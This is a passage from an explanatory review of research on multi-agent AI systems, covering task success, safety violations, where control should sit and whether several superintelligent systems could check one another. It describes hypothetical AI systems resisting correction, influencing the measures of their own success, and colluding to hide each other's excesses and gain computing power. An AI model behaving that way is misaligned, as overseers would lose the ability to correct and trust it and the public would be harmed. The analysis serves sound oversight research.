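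Yang and Shi (2026) ran a larger test of the 45% rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Following a plan they had published in advance, they simulated about 7,950 customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The group did worse than one agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met the study's main technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In the two comparisons where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the group did worse by 13 and 22 points.

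About a third of the group's conversations ran out of budget, although the limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. The budget doesn't fully explain the group's results, because when Yang and Shi repeated three comparisons without a limit, the group at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as much text.

The group also had an unusual handicap. Its orchestrator didn't have access to the definitions of the database tools, so it sometimes called for tools that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as given. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it, and they used no top-tier models as agents. The study is good evidence against this design but weaker evidence against groups in general.

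Other work suggests that much of the advantage reported for groups of agents comes from the extra computing they do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) allowed a single agent and groups the same amount of thinking, and found that the single agent matched or beat five kinds of group unless it had trouble using its context. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) reports that a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found equally cheap plans for five electricity systems whether it worked as one agent or several, while for three others the group's plans cost slightly more.

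*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains such results as a trade-off between the accuracy one agent loses on a long context and the accuracy a group loses at handoffs. Suppose one agent gets 80% of long invoice files right. Three agents that each handle a third of the file get their own part right 95% of the time, so all three parts are right 86% of the time. If each of two handoffs preserves everything important 97% of the time, the group gets 81% of files right, slightly more than the single agent. At 95% per handoff, the group gets only 77% right. A company could measure these rates on its own work before choosing a design. On an accounting task, the paper's model used such measurements to predict which design would do better, and its estimate of the group's success rate was within 9 percentage points of the actual rate.

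### Finishing a task is not the same as staying within authority

None of these success rates measures safety. A company would rather have a payment system that processes 80 of 100 invoices and pays no fraudulent ones than a system that processes 95 and pays three fraudulent ones, even though the second completes more work.

Yang and Shi come closest to measuring authority. They counted failed conversations in which a system made a database change it shouldn't have. The single agent did this in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the group in 43, a difference that could be due to chance. The group also made none of the necessary changes in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent, so some of its caution may be inactivity. In the one comparison where wrongful changes fell by half, from 28 to 14, the group failed through inaction or an exhausted budget 35 more times than the single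 agent.

That group divided the labour but not really the authority. The policy adviser could only advise, and the database agent had no formal veto over the orchestrator's orders. Yang and Shi outline a version in which the adviser could block an order, but they didn't test it.

Studies that measure safety directly mostly find that groups of agents are less safe than single agents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on requests that look harmless but lead to harm. The same model completed more of the harmful tasks in multi-agent frameworks than alone. Larger models also tended to complete more of them, so raising a system's success rate can make it less safe.

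*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found substantially more violations of safety rules in groups of agents than in single agents, mainly in the information agents passed on and the resources they used. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a lone agent can't break a rule about sharing information with other agents. Violations also increased with the number of actions a system took, and a group may take more actions to do the same job.

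The safety of a group of agents depends heavily on its design. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) concludes that no arrangement is always safer. Shared memory sometimes helped agents recognise a danger and sometimes helped them cooperate on a harmful task. When the agents had specialised roles, some models with weaker safety training completed four times as many harmful tasks.

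These results cast doubt on the assumption that adding agents adds safety. They don't show that a careful division of authority fails, because most of the groups weren't built to give one agent separate evidence and the power to refuse another. He and Yu's mixed quorum, which had separate roles and vetoes, let through far fewer unsafe changes than a single agent, but it was a prototype that its designers tested themselves.

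### Where control should sit

A company that chooses several agents has to decide whether one supervisor should control them or each agent should apply the rules itself. Caldeira and Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, compared both designs and a mixture of them on open-ended questions. When each agent applied the rules, its reasoning was easier to follow, but extra checks and retries made the system much slower than the central and mixed designs, which gave answers of similar quality. Answering questions involves little authority, however, so this comparison is better evidence about speed than about what happens when an attacker takes control of the supervisor.

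Suppose the company has ten payment agents, and a thief could steal 50,000 euros through each before anyone noticed. If a supervisor can order all ten to pay, a thief who takes over the supervisor could steal 500,000 euros. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the average annual loss is 5,000 euros. Without a supervisor, the thief might have a separate 1% chance of taking over each agent. The average annual loss is still 5,000 euros (10 × 1% × 50,000), but the company has about a 10% chance of losing something and almost no chance of losing the full 500,000 euros.

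If losing 500,000 euros would bankrupt a company, it should prefer ten separate payment agents to a supervisor that could lose that much. Dividing authority loses this advantage if the same trick fools all ten agents. A supervisor is also easier to defend, because the company can concentrate its security work in one place. If that lowers the chance of a takeover to 0.2%, the average loss falls to 1,000 euros.

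The company can avoid much of this dilemma by limiting what the supervisor may do. If the supervisor can assign work and block payments but can't authorise them, a thief who takes it over can cause delays but can't order a transfer. The thief could still stop it from blocking other frauds, so the supervisor shouldn't be the only check.

The supervisor also doesn't have to be the most capable agent. In Kim and colleagues' web tests, groups did only 2 to 5 percentage points better when the weaker model gave the orders and the stronger one did the work than when the roles were reversed. Though the differences are small, the results give the company little reason to put its most powerful model in charge, and a fixed program may be enough for tasks such as counting spending.

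Removing the supervisor creates a different problem, because someone has to look at the task as a whole. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* describes groups in which each specialist saw only a harmless-looking part of a harmful task, while the orchestrator divided the task without considering its safety. This gives the payment company another reason to check the whole sequence of steps just before the money leaves.

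### An AI far more capable than its overseers

So far, the company's staff could understand what its agents did if they took enough time. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers a case where people can't, in which an AI far more capable than any person or institution holds a limited public office, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The constitution fixes the limits of the office, people can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, so the remaining problems are about governance rather than bad intentions.

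Rost compares this office with a central bank. A central bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders explain themselves to the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. These checks work fairly independently, so legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a secretive bank. But all three depend on the overseers being able to judge the bank's work for themselves. With the AI, the overseers couldn't tell whether its published reasons were sound or its testimony was honest, and they wouldn't know when to remove it, so all three checks would fail together. The AI might even understand the measures of its success better than the overseers did, and be able to influence those measures.

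The payment company can face a mild version of this problem with ordinary agents. A reviewer facing 400 decisions a day has approvals, logs and a stop order, but these controls do little good if she has no time to understand what the agents are doing.

Rost's framework has six conditions, and failing any one is enough to reject a proposal. Rost finds that the AI office fails four of them, and that better technology wouldn't change this. Better institutions might solve two of the four problems, the tendency of the AI's job to keep growing and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, Rost argues, need new political theory to explain how people can accept reasons they can't follow and how they can remain free under a power they can't effectively challenge.

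The AI's failure on legitimacy follows largely from how Rost describes it. The AI is by definition beyond human understanding, and the framework requires people to understand its reasons. Rost replies that the framework doesn't guarantee failure, since it gives mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the conditions are reasonable, but the AI's failure still depends largely on its definition. Rost accepts that this failure might disappear if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden and people could follow it with better tools. The explanation of why the checks fail together is more useful, since it applies whenever overseers can't judge the work, whatever the reason.

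### Whether several such systems would help

Rost considers only one AI and leaves open whether several AIs with different goals could check one another, though the paper suggests that any workable proposal would need something similar. The table gives the likely effect of having several systems for each of Rost's six conditions.

| Condition | Problem with one system | Likely effect of several |
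|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can follow the reasons for decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond them | Little, since they couldn't follow the other systems either |
| Accountability: overseers can judge and penalise it | They can't tell whether it is doing well | Some help, if one system can expose another's mistake in a form people can check |
| Corrigibility: people can correct or stop it | It may be able to resist | Uncertain, since the others might help to stop it or might protect it |
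| Non-domination: no one has unchecked power over people | Its abilities give it such power | Each system may have less, but together they could have as much |
| Subsidiarity: authority stays at the lowest level that can do the job | Its success leads people to give it more work | Some help, if each system has a separate job and the boundaries hold |
| Resilience: one failure doesn't bring down the rest | Everything depends on one system | Considerable help, unless they fail for the same reason |

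Several systems would help most when they disagree about something people can check. For example, if one system reports that a country is complying with a weapons treaty and another reports a hidden factory at a particular address, inspectors can visit the address without understanding how the second system reached its conclusion. But if the systems disagree about whether a policy will make war less likely over the next fifty years, people have no such test and may believe whichever system is more persuasive.

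If several AI systems agreed, people who can't evaluate their reasoning couldn't tell whether the systems were all correct, shared a mistake or were working together. Madison could rely on voters as the main control and treat rivalry between the branches as a backup. Here the voters can't judge the work, so control would depend much more on rivalry, and systems with similar training have no obvious reason to be rivals.

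Giving the systems opposing goals would make them rivals, but at least one would then have a goal that differs from what people want. Rivals can also make deals. Two systems that each have the goal of gaining more computing power might stop reporting each other's excesses and share the gains, in ways that harm the public.

Rost suggests restricting this kind of authority to areas where people can judge the results. That would make checks between systems much more useful, but exclude many of the problems people might want such a capable AI to solve. The best candidates are probably tasks like finding the hidden factory, where the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.
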